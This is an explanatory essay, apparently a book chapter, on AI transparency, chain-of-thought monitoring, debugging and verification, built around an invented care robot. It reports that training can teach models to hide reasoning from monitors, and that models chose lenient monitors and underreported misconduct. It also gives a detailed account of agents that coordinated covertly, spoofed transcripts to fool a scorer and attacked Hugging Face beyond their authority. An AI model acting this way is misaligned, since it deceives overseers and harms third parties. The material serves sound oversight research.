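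A model with a higher score isn't always more open. In one test, Astra's actions gave the monitor more evidence than Sol's only because Astra was worse at hiding the same leak.

### Training that removes the evidence

If a monitor can spot bad reasoning, a developer may want to penalise that reasoning during training. But a model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by no longer writing down the reasoning that the monitor detects.

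Suppose the care robot's training strengthens behaviour that families rate highly. In this invented example, an alert earns 5 points because the daughter likes to know, while a quiet reminder earns 2. The manufacturer notices that the robot's reasoning sometimes mentions the daughter's payments, and deducts 6 points whenever it does.

| What the robot does | Reason it writes down | Points |
|---|---|---|
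| Reminds the woman | She asked for privacy | 2 |
| Alerts the daughter | The daughter pays | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Alerts the daughter | A missed tablet is risky | 5 |

The penalty makes the behaviour in the middle row rare, but the last row still scores higher than the first. So the robot keeps sending unwanted alerts, and the nurse who reads its reasoning now finds only a respectable medical concern. If the manufacturer instead lowered the points for unwanted alerts to 1, reminding would score highest whatever reasoning the robot wrote.

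Researchers at OpenAI tried the penalty in 2025, lowering agents' reward whenever their reasoning triggered the monitor. Mild pressure improved the agents' behaviour. But *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu, 2026) summarises the experiment as showing that the pressure could also teach a model to hide its misconduct instead of stopping it. Many researchers therefore want developers to keep the chain of thought out of the reward altogether, even though this gives up one way of improving the model.

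Keeping a model's chain of thought out of the training reward requires care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error, which Anthropic itself had disclosed, went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had affected less than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6.

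Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that noticing the larger error when it first occurred would have taken a few person-hours. Someone could have read 100 random samples of what the reward function received. Another check is to change only the reasoning in a training episode and see whether the reward changes.

The error gives people less reason to trust these models' reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the models learned to hide anything. The Redwood author thinks Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's, but guesses that such errors aren't the main cause. He suspects that the models don't distinguish sharply between their private reasoning and their visible answers, so training that improves the answers changes the reasoning too. He notes that Anthropic's risk report relied little on reading the chain of thought, so these errors may not reflect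 how carefully the company handles safety measures that matter more to its argument.

Reasoning can become uninformative even if training never rewards or penalises it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with faulty rewards based only on the output. In one task, the instructions set a word limit but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to compare two responses that people liked equally, and the reward favoured choosing the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the reward favoured programs that passed only some of the tests.

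The models learned the rewarded behaviour, showing it in at least 93 per cent of cases on the first two tasks and at least 59 per cent on programming. In their reasoning, they mostly still discussed the official instructions. Some models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote answers three times that length. On average, the monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the runs in which a model cheated.

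Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model reasons mainly about its prompt, and the prompt never mentioned the faulty reward. If so, these models need not have been concealing a plan. Yan and Hewitt had a language model look at training runs with different rewards and describe what the reward seemed to favour. When they added that description to the prompt during further training, the models began to discuss the faulty reward in their reasoning. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. The method is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance what is wrong with the reward, and a developer who knew would fix it.

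### What developers disclosed in 2026

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which described monitorability as a new but fragile opportunity. According to the technology news site TNW (2026), they asked developers to publish standardised results and to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

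When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. Monitorability mostly recovered when Astra wrote longer chains of thought, but there were exceptions. On some health questions, a planted opinion changed Astra's answers while its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them.

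Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Emmons and colleagues' argument, which Google DeepMind's alignment team repeats in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), applies only to tasks that a model can't do without its chain of thought. As models improve, they can do more of the dangerous tasks without writing anything, so the argument covers fewer of them.

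Another warning sign is how well a model can control its reasoning. OpenAI tests this with harmless style instructions, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These results don't show that a model uses this control to mislead anyone. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning in training, and it was still investigating the cause.

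OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it respects safety restrictions better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misconduct 34 times and Sol 73 times. I find this only partly reassuring, because Astra's reasoning gives monitors less information. OpenAI asks readers to consider these results alongside the limits of its monitoring. It says it won't accept a further decline in its ability to monitor reasoning beyond some point unless it has new ways to show that a model is well behaved.

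Google DeepMind made a milder disclosure about Gemini 4 Argon. Davies and Bearman quote the company as saying that monitoring the model is "more challenging compared to past models", but that its reasoning remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". When the two models' reasoning was equally long, Argon controlled its reasoning no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, and found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its reasoning slightly better than Mythos Preview.

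Davies and Bearman checked the three companies' disclosures up to mid-October 2026. All three fully report how much the reasoning helps a monitor, but only part of what the other four conditions call for. Their methods also differ too much for readers to compare the companies directly. OpenAI faced heavy criticism for what it disclosed about Astra and still released the model, so Davies and Bearman conclude that concern for reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

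OpenAI also claims that chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, had it been running. Its technical report makes a similar claim about the safeguards in its public products. Both claims are plausible, but they come from the company that left the safeguards out, and nobody can rerun the attack to test them. They also concern earlier models, mainly an internal one of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The claim about monitoring may therefore not hold for models whose reasoning reveals as little as Astra's.

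### Asking a model to report itself

A model might report its own misconduct when monitors struggle to find it. Golchin and Wetter gave four models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6) a tool for calling a monitor mid-task. They set up 150 cases that tempted the models to follow a planted hint, use a leaked answer, or tailor advice to a personal trait such as the user's age. GPT-5 then read each complete session and judged whether it contained misconduct and, if so, how severe.

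When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16 per cent of the cases that warranted it. The figure rose to about 87 per cent when they had to use the reporting tool at least once, and to about 147 per cent when their evaluation depended on using it. The increase came from minor cases, and the figure can exceed 100 per cent because the models also reported sessions in which GPT-5 had found nothing wrong.

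Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models never reported severe misconduct. But in one of their own examples, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did report a case that GPT-5 had judged severe, although it described the case as minor. A nurse who received such a report would know to check, but might not treat it as urgent.

The models also tended to choose the monitor they could expect to be most lenient. Most preferred an AI monitor to a human one, and when the choice included junior, senior and lead human reviewers, they almost never called the lead. They often said they chose the AI for its efficiency, although the tool's description did not mention efficiency.

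Golchin and Wetter interpret the low rates as unwillingness, because these models are good at using tools. But a model may follow a hint without registering that it did, and so have nothing to report. GPT-5's verdicts could also be wrong, and the cases were far milder than breaking into a company's systems. Training may help. Golchin and Wetter cite work by Lee and colleagues, who trained agents to report their own scheming. This reduced undetected cases more than comparable outside monitors did.

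### Making the reasoning easier to oversee

Cui and colleagues trained a model to show, as it reasons, which answer it would give if it had to stop thinking at that point. This requires less of the model than judging its own conduct. They first interrupted a model at each step of its reasoning and made it answer. Wherever the answer changed, they inserted the new one into the reasoning after a special marker, then trained the model on the result. Other markers indicate whether the model will continue or stop, and a monitor can insert them to make it do either.

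Cui and colleagues tested the safety benefits in a simulated grid world, where a model must reach a series of objects while avoiding hazards such as water or lava. It fails if it breaks the safety rules too often. A small Qwen3 model succeeded in 46 per cent of runs both before and after it learned to use the markers, so the markers alone didn't make it safer. They then added a monitor that checked each working answer against rules built from earlier runs. If the model settled on an unsafe move, the monitor substituted the last safe one it had considered, or made it do nothing. Success rose to 96 per cent. In over 80 per cent of cases where the reasoning ended in an unsafe move, the model had considered a safe one earlier.

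Part of this gain comes from the rules, which could have blocked unsafe moves without any markers. The markers add a replacement move from the model's own reasoning, so the model doesn't have to start again. Language models were much worse monitors than the rules, even with the markers. On a measure that combines missed hazards and false alarms, the best language model scored 66 per cent and the rules scored 99.5 per cent.

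Cui and colleagues mainly studied tasks with short answers, and they warn that the model doesn't always follow an inserted marker. They also point out that a company could use the markers to steer a model's reasoning without telling users.

The care robot's working answer might change from "remind her" to "alert the daughter", and a monitor could restore the reminder before the robot sent a message. But the monitor would need a rule for telling a wrongful alert from a justified one. The rule is simple in the grid world, where water is always a hazard if the instructions forbid it. For the care robot, someone must first decide when a patient's health outweighs keeping her confidence.

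## Finding and repairing faults after a failure

Suppose nothing stops the care robot's message. The daughter reads it and argues with her mother, who complains to the manufacturer. The engineers can't undo the disclosure, but if they find out why the robot told the daughter, they may be able to keep it from disclosing another confidence.

### Five steps from the event to the repair

The engineers have to record what happened, reconstruct it, find the cause, change the robot and test it again. An ordinary log of inputs and actions helps with most of these steps, and an explanation can add to it.

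| Step | What the log gives | What an explanation adds | What can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The refusal at 8.00 and the message at 8.20 | The robot's stated reasons | The robot kept no log |
| Reconstruct | The order of events | Which events the robot treated as relevant | Gaps or altered entries |
| Locate the cause | Inputs to vary in a replay | A suspicion to test first | The model is no longer available |
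| Change | A way to undo a wrong input | Sometimes, the part to change | The cause has no separate part, or does useful work elsewhere |
| Retest | Whether the act recurs | Whether the old reasoning recurs | The test covers too few situations |

Suppose the robot runs on a language model. The log shows that the woman's request for silence reached the model before it sent the message, which rules out a fault in the speech software. In its chain of thought, the model wrote, "Her daughter is her carer, and carers should hear about refusals." An engineer can test whether this reason affected the decision by deleting the word "carer" from the contact list and replaying the morning's events. If the robot sends the message in 60 of 100 replays with the word in the list and only 10 of 100 without it (the figures are invented), the engineer has found a cause.

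She could have found the fault without the chain of thought by changing each input in turn, but she knew where to look first from reading it. If it had been unfaithful, deleting the word would have made no difference, and she would have lost an afternoon. Unfaithful explanations therefore do less harm in debugging than elsewhere, as long as someone tests them.

She knows the cause but still has to find a repair. She can't delete the word permanently, because the robot also uses it to decide whom to ring if the woman falls. She could have edited Rule 1 in the old rule table, but a language model has no "tell carers" entry to edit. She could add an instruction, retrain the model on new examples or put a rule between the model and the telephone, but she would have to try them to find out which works. Somebody also has to decide what carers should be told, which debugging can't settle.

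The retest takes many runs. If the robot still sends the alert with probability p, the chance that n independent replays all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. After 300 clean replays, the engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. A company whose robots meet 1,000 such refusals a day could still have up to ten breaches daily. Because all 300 replays concern the same morning, she also needs to test the robot with other patients, other ways of asking for privacy, and cases in which it ought to ring the daughter.

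### A flight recorder for robots

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store what the robot senses and the relevant parts of its internal state. They argued that investigators would need this record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and to establish who was responsible.

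The idea went into a standard on transparency from the IEEE, an engineers' professional body that publishes technical standards. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft of what became IEEE 7001. It defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information has to be honest, bear on the causes of what the system did, and come in a form that the stakeholder can understand. Because people need different things, the standard has five audiences:

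- End users need to predict what the system will do.
- The general public and bystanders need to know that it is a machine and what data it collects about them.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how its makers checked it.
- Accident investigators need to discover what happened and why.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret the investigators' findings, and may want to see how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

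For each audience there is a scale from 0 to 5, and a system can score high on one scale and low on another. For end users, level 1 is a manual and level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?" Level 4 adds questions such as what the robot would do if its user forgot her medicine. The levels for accident investigators, in a shortened version for robots, are as follows:

| Level | What the robot needs |
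|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and can play it back |
| 2 | A data logger that records sensor inputs, user commands and the outputs to motors and other actuators, with dates and times |
| 3 | As level 2, but the logger follows an existing open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | As level 3, and the logger also records the reasons for those decisions |
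| 5 | As level 4, and the designers also give investigators tools for visualising the log |

A level 2 log from the woman's flat would contain her refusal and the outgoing message. Level 3 would add the decision to alert the family, and level 4 would add the reason for it. Simple planners can come close to the top of this scale. For example, Instinct logs what released each of R5's drives, and ABOD3 displays the plan as it runs.

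Level 4 is harder for a language model to meet in substance, because the reasons in its log may not be the actual reasons for what it did. The working group argued over the related question of whether a system should supply an interpretation or only the raw record, since an interpretation can introduce bias and error.

The standard doesn't require every robot to reach level 5, and Winfield and colleagues leave the choice of level to risk assessments. In one worked example, an invented company chooses level 3 for a planned hospital cleaning robot because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. An invented robot teddy bear gets level 2, after a risk assessment found that any accident would be almost impossible to investigate without a logger. A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so Winfield and colleagues warn that describing a system only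 as "compliant" would be misleading.

They also acknowledge that transparency can conflict with privacy. The cleaning robot's logger must not store personal data, but the care robot's logger could hardly avoid storing it, because the woman's request for silence is the evidence. Her secret could then leak from the logger too.

### Planted bugs

A perfect recording shows a learned model's inputs and outputs, but the fault may lie inside the model. Feature attributions, which score the inputs, are an obvious tool for finding it. Researchers test them by planting a fault and checking whether the attributions reveal it.

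In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether attributions, which highlight the areas of a picture that supposedly mattered, could reveal faults in image classifiers. When they trained a model on animals that always appeared against a particular background, the highlighting revealed that the model relied on the background. It didn't reliably expose wrong labels in the training data. Some methods gave much the same highlighting after the researchers replaced the numbers in the model's upper layers with random ones, so those methods could not have revealed damage there. People asked to spot defective models mostly judged by whether the models' labels were right and made little use of the highlighting.

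In that background test, the researchers knew what to look for, which an engineer usually doesn't. A 2022 follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on irrelevant signals in images, including X-rays. The explanations were of little use when the tester didn't know the signal in advance, especially if it was something like a slight blur, which has no outline to highlight. Some attributions also pointed to a signal the model wasn't using, which would lead an engineer to try to fix a fault that didn't exist.

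Later work also found weaknesses in attribution methods. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues planted 12 hidden triggers in an image model and tested 16 attribution methods. The methods often failed to identify the triggers, even when the researchers supplied pictures containing them. Casper and colleagues see a more general weakness in tools that depend on a given dataset, because such tools can only describe how the model responds to inputs that somebody has already thought of. This suggests using attributions to check an existing suspicion, such as the engineer's about the word "carer", and using other methods to form one.

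### A search for a hidden objective

In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a fault that was harder to find. They first trained it on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The documents described 52 quirks of these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit many of these quirks, for example by adding chocolate to dishes where nobody wants it. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, whatever the user wanted, and it had also learned not to admit this when asked.

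Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model and why, without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data all found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking the model into odd behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, did not find the objective.

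Access to the training data was a large advantage because the data contained the documents about the quirks. But one failure doesn't prove that outsiders can never succeed. A manufacturer that rents its care robot's language model from another company would be in the fourth team's position. Repairing the model wasn't part of the game, so the teams stopped at the diagnosis.

### A cause found and changed

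*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) studied models that learned to give one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, and then began to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare the models' internal activity before and after this training. One feature that had become more active also responded to morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

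To find out whether the feature was a cause, they strengthened it in a normal model, which then gave malicious answers, and weakened it in a faulty model, which then gave fewer. They also trained a faulty model on a few hundred examples of good answers. When they tested it again, it mostly behaved well.

This example covers every step from fault to retest, but the explanation contributed less to the last repair than it might seem, because an engineer could have tried training on good answers without knowing about the feature. The feature may be more useful as an early warning, since engineers can look for it in the next model before anyone complains. The researchers also had an advantage over the care robot's engineer, because they had caused the fault themselves and could compare the model with a copy that didn't have it.

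### Reading the reasoning behind the Hugging Face attack

Nobody planted the fault that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the test's 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of them have not been solved by any model.

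OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they could all reach Artifactory, a store of software packages. On 8 July some began leaving each other messages in its folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 took part in the attack. Before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had run their own code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

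For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. To check how complete the set of transcripts was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

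The agents' reasoning shows that they searched Hugging Face for details of an automated scorer they expected to face, so that they could fool it. Their actions alone looked like an attempt to steal answers, and in late July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching the site's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. But they already had the answers, because within hours of starting the message board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't think they could use these answers, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag.

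As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated. Much of the attack was therefore based on a false belief about how OpenAI would mark the test, and a list of commands would not have revealed that belief.

METR had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

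| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records of other attempts were the main motive for about 30. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. The two accounts overlap, since an agent might want the record of another attempt either to copy its solution or to learn how the scorer had handled it. Many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

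The reasoning also shows that agents knew they were exceeding their authority. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents set limits. One refused to take part at all, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Across all the transcripts, it found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

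In one respect, the agents' reasoning was better evidence than the record of their actions. The agents wanted to fool the scorer they imagined, so they developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain such fakes. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST", and the agent then noted in its reasoning that the fake had worked. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones.

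The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought out of the training reward. If so, that policy preserved some of the best evidence in the case.

### What the investigators could not settle

A reason that appears in 97 chains of thought is a strong lead, but not yet a proven cause. The obvious test would be to run the agents again, tell them that nobody will check how they get the flag, and see whether they leave Hugging Face alone. METR couldn't do this because about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. Those restrictions are understandable for a model that had just broken into another company, but they also removed the means of testing explanations of what it did.

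Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied on agents using GPT-5.6 Sol to read them and didn't have time to check the labels for motives in detail. Sol had powered about 5 per cent of the attackers, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

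OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where the report notes otherwise. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including how the agents' motives arose.

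OpenAI investigated the training itself by rereading the reasoning from old runs. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. The agent found a weakness that let it reach the hidden original, copied the library and received a reward. OpenAI also found that agents probed forbidden infrastructure more often as one of the training runs behind the research model progressed. They sent each other unauthorised messages about as often as before, but serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

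These findings make it plausible that training had rewarded the habits that led to the attack. No one could have seen this from the scores alone, because a copied answer and an honest one both counted as successes. But a rise during training doesn't show how much each reward contributed, and no outsider has checked the analysis.

### Repairing the wrong fault

OpenAI had already made one repair before the attack. The security alert of 27 June led staff to agents using Artifactory as a message board. The staff correctly explained what was happening, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after Artifactory had broken down, OpenAI discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. The company rebuilt the system, blocked the weakness the agents had used, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within about a day, the agents reached the internet through a different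 weakness.

The first repair closed one way out but didn't remove the agents' reasons for seeking one. The agents still had impossible tasks and large budgets for working on them, and the research model had trained while the earlier message board existed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't recognised the significance of the messages.

After the attack, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the environment where agents run, and shut down the research model and others derived from it. It is also restricting network access and isolating risky agents behind several independent barriers. It extended its monitoring of chains of thought, which it believes would have caught the attack, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious warning is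 a false alarm.

Most of these measures would limit the damage even if OpenAI had misunderstood the agents' motives. The planned changes to training depend more on whether it understood them correctly. These changes include discouraging models from exploiting weaknesses in rewards and teaching them to resist harmful messages from other agents. OpenAI can't simply remove, through training, the persistence that kept the agents working on impossible tasks, because long and difficult work requires it.

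OpenAI built a retest that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. This is encouraging for customers, but those experiments changed the model's circumstances and didn't test a repair to its training. To test a repair, OpenAI would have to train a model with the corrected rewards and test it in a bare environment, with an impossible task and a message from another agent offering a way to cheat.

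## Designing and checking for the intended behaviour

The manufacturer could also have looked for the care robot's faults before putting it in anyone's flat, by stating what the robot must do, building it to do that, and checking that it does. This doesn't require the robot to explain its reasons, and a fault found at this stage takes some engineering time to fix but doesn't expose a patient's secret.

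To design and check for the intended behaviour, engineers can prove that a program meets a specification, build models that people can read, limit what a system can do while it runs, or assemble the evidence into a written argument that the system is safe enough to use. The robot's original rule table is a good place to start because it is small enough to check completely.

### Sixteen combinations

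Rule 1 of the table has the robot alert the daughter when the woman refuses a dose, harm is likely and the daughter is reachable, whether or not the woman has asked for privacy. Rule 2 has it remind the woman after any other refusal, and Rule 3 has it wait. Suppose the manufacturer's doctors now require the robot to tell someone whenever the patient refuses a dose and harm is likely.

The engineers first have to ask what "some person" means. The woman is a person, so on a literal reading the robot could meet the requirement by reminding her. The doctors meant somebody else who could help. With that settled, an engineer can go through all sixteen combinations of the four inputs in a few minutes:

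| Dose refused | Harm likely | Privacy requested | Daughter reachable | Action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Either | Wait | Doesn't apply (8 combinations) |
| Yes | No | Either | Either | Remind | Doesn't apply (4 combinations) |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Alert daughter | Met |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Alert daughter | Met |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Remind | Fails |
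| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Remind | Fails |

The robot fails in two combinations, both with the daughter unreachable. Rule 1 then no longer applies, so the robot follows Rule 2 and responds to a dangerous refusal as it would to a refused vitamin pill.

Explanations of the robot's ordinary alerts would never reveal this. In each one, the robot would correctly report that the woman refused, that harm was likely and that it could reach her daughter. The failures happen on mornings when the robot sends no alert, and the daughter can't ask about a message she never got. The woman could ask why the robot only reminded her, and if it answered faithfully, it would mention that it couldn't reach her daughter. But she wanted to be left alone, so she has little reason to complain.

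The failure would also be rare in any one flat. Suppose a patient makes one risky refusal a month and her daughter can't be reached one time in fifty. The robot would then fail about once every four years, but 1,000 such robots would fail about 240 times a year.

The engineers add a rule below Rule 1: if the patient refuses a dose, harm is likely, and the daughter is unreachable, call the care company's duty nurse. Then they check all sixteen combinations again, since a new rule can take over cases that an older one handled well. The requirement holds in all of them. The two combinations that had failed now lead to a call to the nurse, and the other fourteen lead to the same actions as before.

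This result assumes that the nurse answers. If the engineers add "nurse reachable" as a fifth input, there are 32 combinations, and the robot fails in two of them because it can reach neither the daughter nor the nurse. The engineers could make the robot keep ringing until someone picks up, but the requirement would then concern a sequence of events, which a table of single choices can't represent.

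### Verifying an agent's ethical choices

Model checking can deal with sequences of events. An engineer describes the system and writes the required property in logic, and a program called a model checker works through every state the described system can reach. If the property fails, the engineer gets a counterexample, the exact sequence of events that breaks it. The counterexample partly explains the failure by showing how it comes about, before it has harmed anyone.

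Researchers used this method on ETHAN, the agent that ranks an unmanned aircraft's plans by an ethical policy. Dennis and Fisher report checking, among other properties, that ETHAN selects a plan that breaks an ethical principle only if all the other available plans are worse. The check covers every flight that the model allows, whereas a flight log could show only that ETHAN had followed the policy on one flight.

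The proof depends on the researchers' assumption that earlier testing or verification had made the aircraft's routine behaviour acceptable. They used the ethical policy only for exceptional circumstances. ETHAN also relies on the planner to label each plan with the principles it would break. If the planner does not label a plan as endangering people on the ground, ETHAN can choose that plan without violating its policy, and the proof would still be valid.

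A proof can also cover a slightly different version of the system from the one in use. Researchers verified an if-then version of Winfield's consequence engine, but the wheeled robots used weighted scores, so the proof applies to them only if both versions always lead to the same choice.

Dennis and Fisher point out that designers can code a set of rules incorrectly or write rules that don't reflect people's values. Model checking can catch the first mistake but not the second. An engineer could equally use it to prove that the aggressive robot in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* always misleads the player. Dennis and Fisher still think that machines that could seriously damage a moral value should be verified to high standards, as safety-critical systems already are.

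### Readable models instead of explained ones

The table's input "harm likely" may come from a learned model that nobody can interpret. In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against using such models for serious decisions.

Rudin starts with the limits of explaining a black-box model after the fact. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a reader can't tell which group their own case belongs to. Many developers accept this because they expect a readable model to be less accurate, but Rudin argues that there is often no such trade-off when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or medical history.

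Her best-known example is COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately. She concludes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. She accepts that readable models can take more expertise and computing time to build.

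The care robot's harm model is easy to replace if it consists only of the invented figures given earlier. The chance of harm was 60 per cent when a patient refused a heart tablet after missing a dose, and 20 per cent or less in the other three cases. If the robot counts anything above 30 per cent as likely harm, one rule gives the same result as the model in all four cases: harm is likely if the patient refuses a heart tablet and also missed yesterday's. A cardiologist can dispute this rule, and the engineers can include it in their check of the table.

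In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) largely agree with Rudin about post-hoc explanations, writing that a separate explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. As an alternative to requiring every model to be readable, they want qualified experts to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without claiming to know how the system works. For the care robot, doctors could compare the predictions of harm with what later happened to the patients.

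This alternative matters most where no readable substitute exists. Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of facts about people, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can produce conversation as a language model does. Expert testing shows how often the model is right, but it gives a patient whose case the model gets wrong no rule that she or her doctor could challenge. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, so they object mainly to offering those explanations to users as a reason for trust.

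A readable model can still be unfair. The three rules that rival COMPAS count being a young man against a defendant, but because the rules are readable, the defendant and his lawyer can see this and object.

### Why a stated reason should not authorise an act

If the care robot runs on a language model, its manufacturer can't read the model or check all its possible inputs. But the manufacturer can still add software that controls which of the model's messages reach the telephone. The governors described earlier are an example of such a run-time limit.

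Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns that plausible explanations can become substitutes for evidence, for example when a model asserts that a change to a firewall is low-risk. This is a risk in any design that makes the model give a reason and lets the message through if the reason sounds good. Dykstra also argues that once people delegate actions to software, their incomplete understanding of it becomes a problem of authority as well as knowledge, because they have to decide what the software may do without fully understanding it.

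Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, turn the explanation into a form whose entries a server can check. The agent fills it in before each action, and the server compares it with facts that the agent doesn't control:

| What the agent states | What the server compares it with |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the action | A record of what the user asked for |
| The tool it wants to use | A registry of tools and a list of those approved for the task |
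| The expected effect, such as the recipient, the amount or the data fields | The actual command and the limits of the user's request |
| The permission it relies on | The current policy |
| The level of risk | The server's own risk rating |
| Any untrusted material behind the request | The server's record of sources |

Suppose the woman asks the robot to tell her daughter when the pharmacy will deliver. The robot drafts a message that gives the delivery time and adds that her mother has refused her tablet. For data fields, Zhu and Wang's rule is:

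fields in the command ⊆ fields the agent declares ⊆ fields the user's request allows

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on its left must also be on its right. If the robot declares only the delivery time, the server blocks the message because the command also contains an undeclared refusal. If the robot declares the refusal too, the server still blocks the message because the declaration goes beyond the woman's request. The robot may add that a daughter has a right to know, but free text like this doesn't affect the server's decision.

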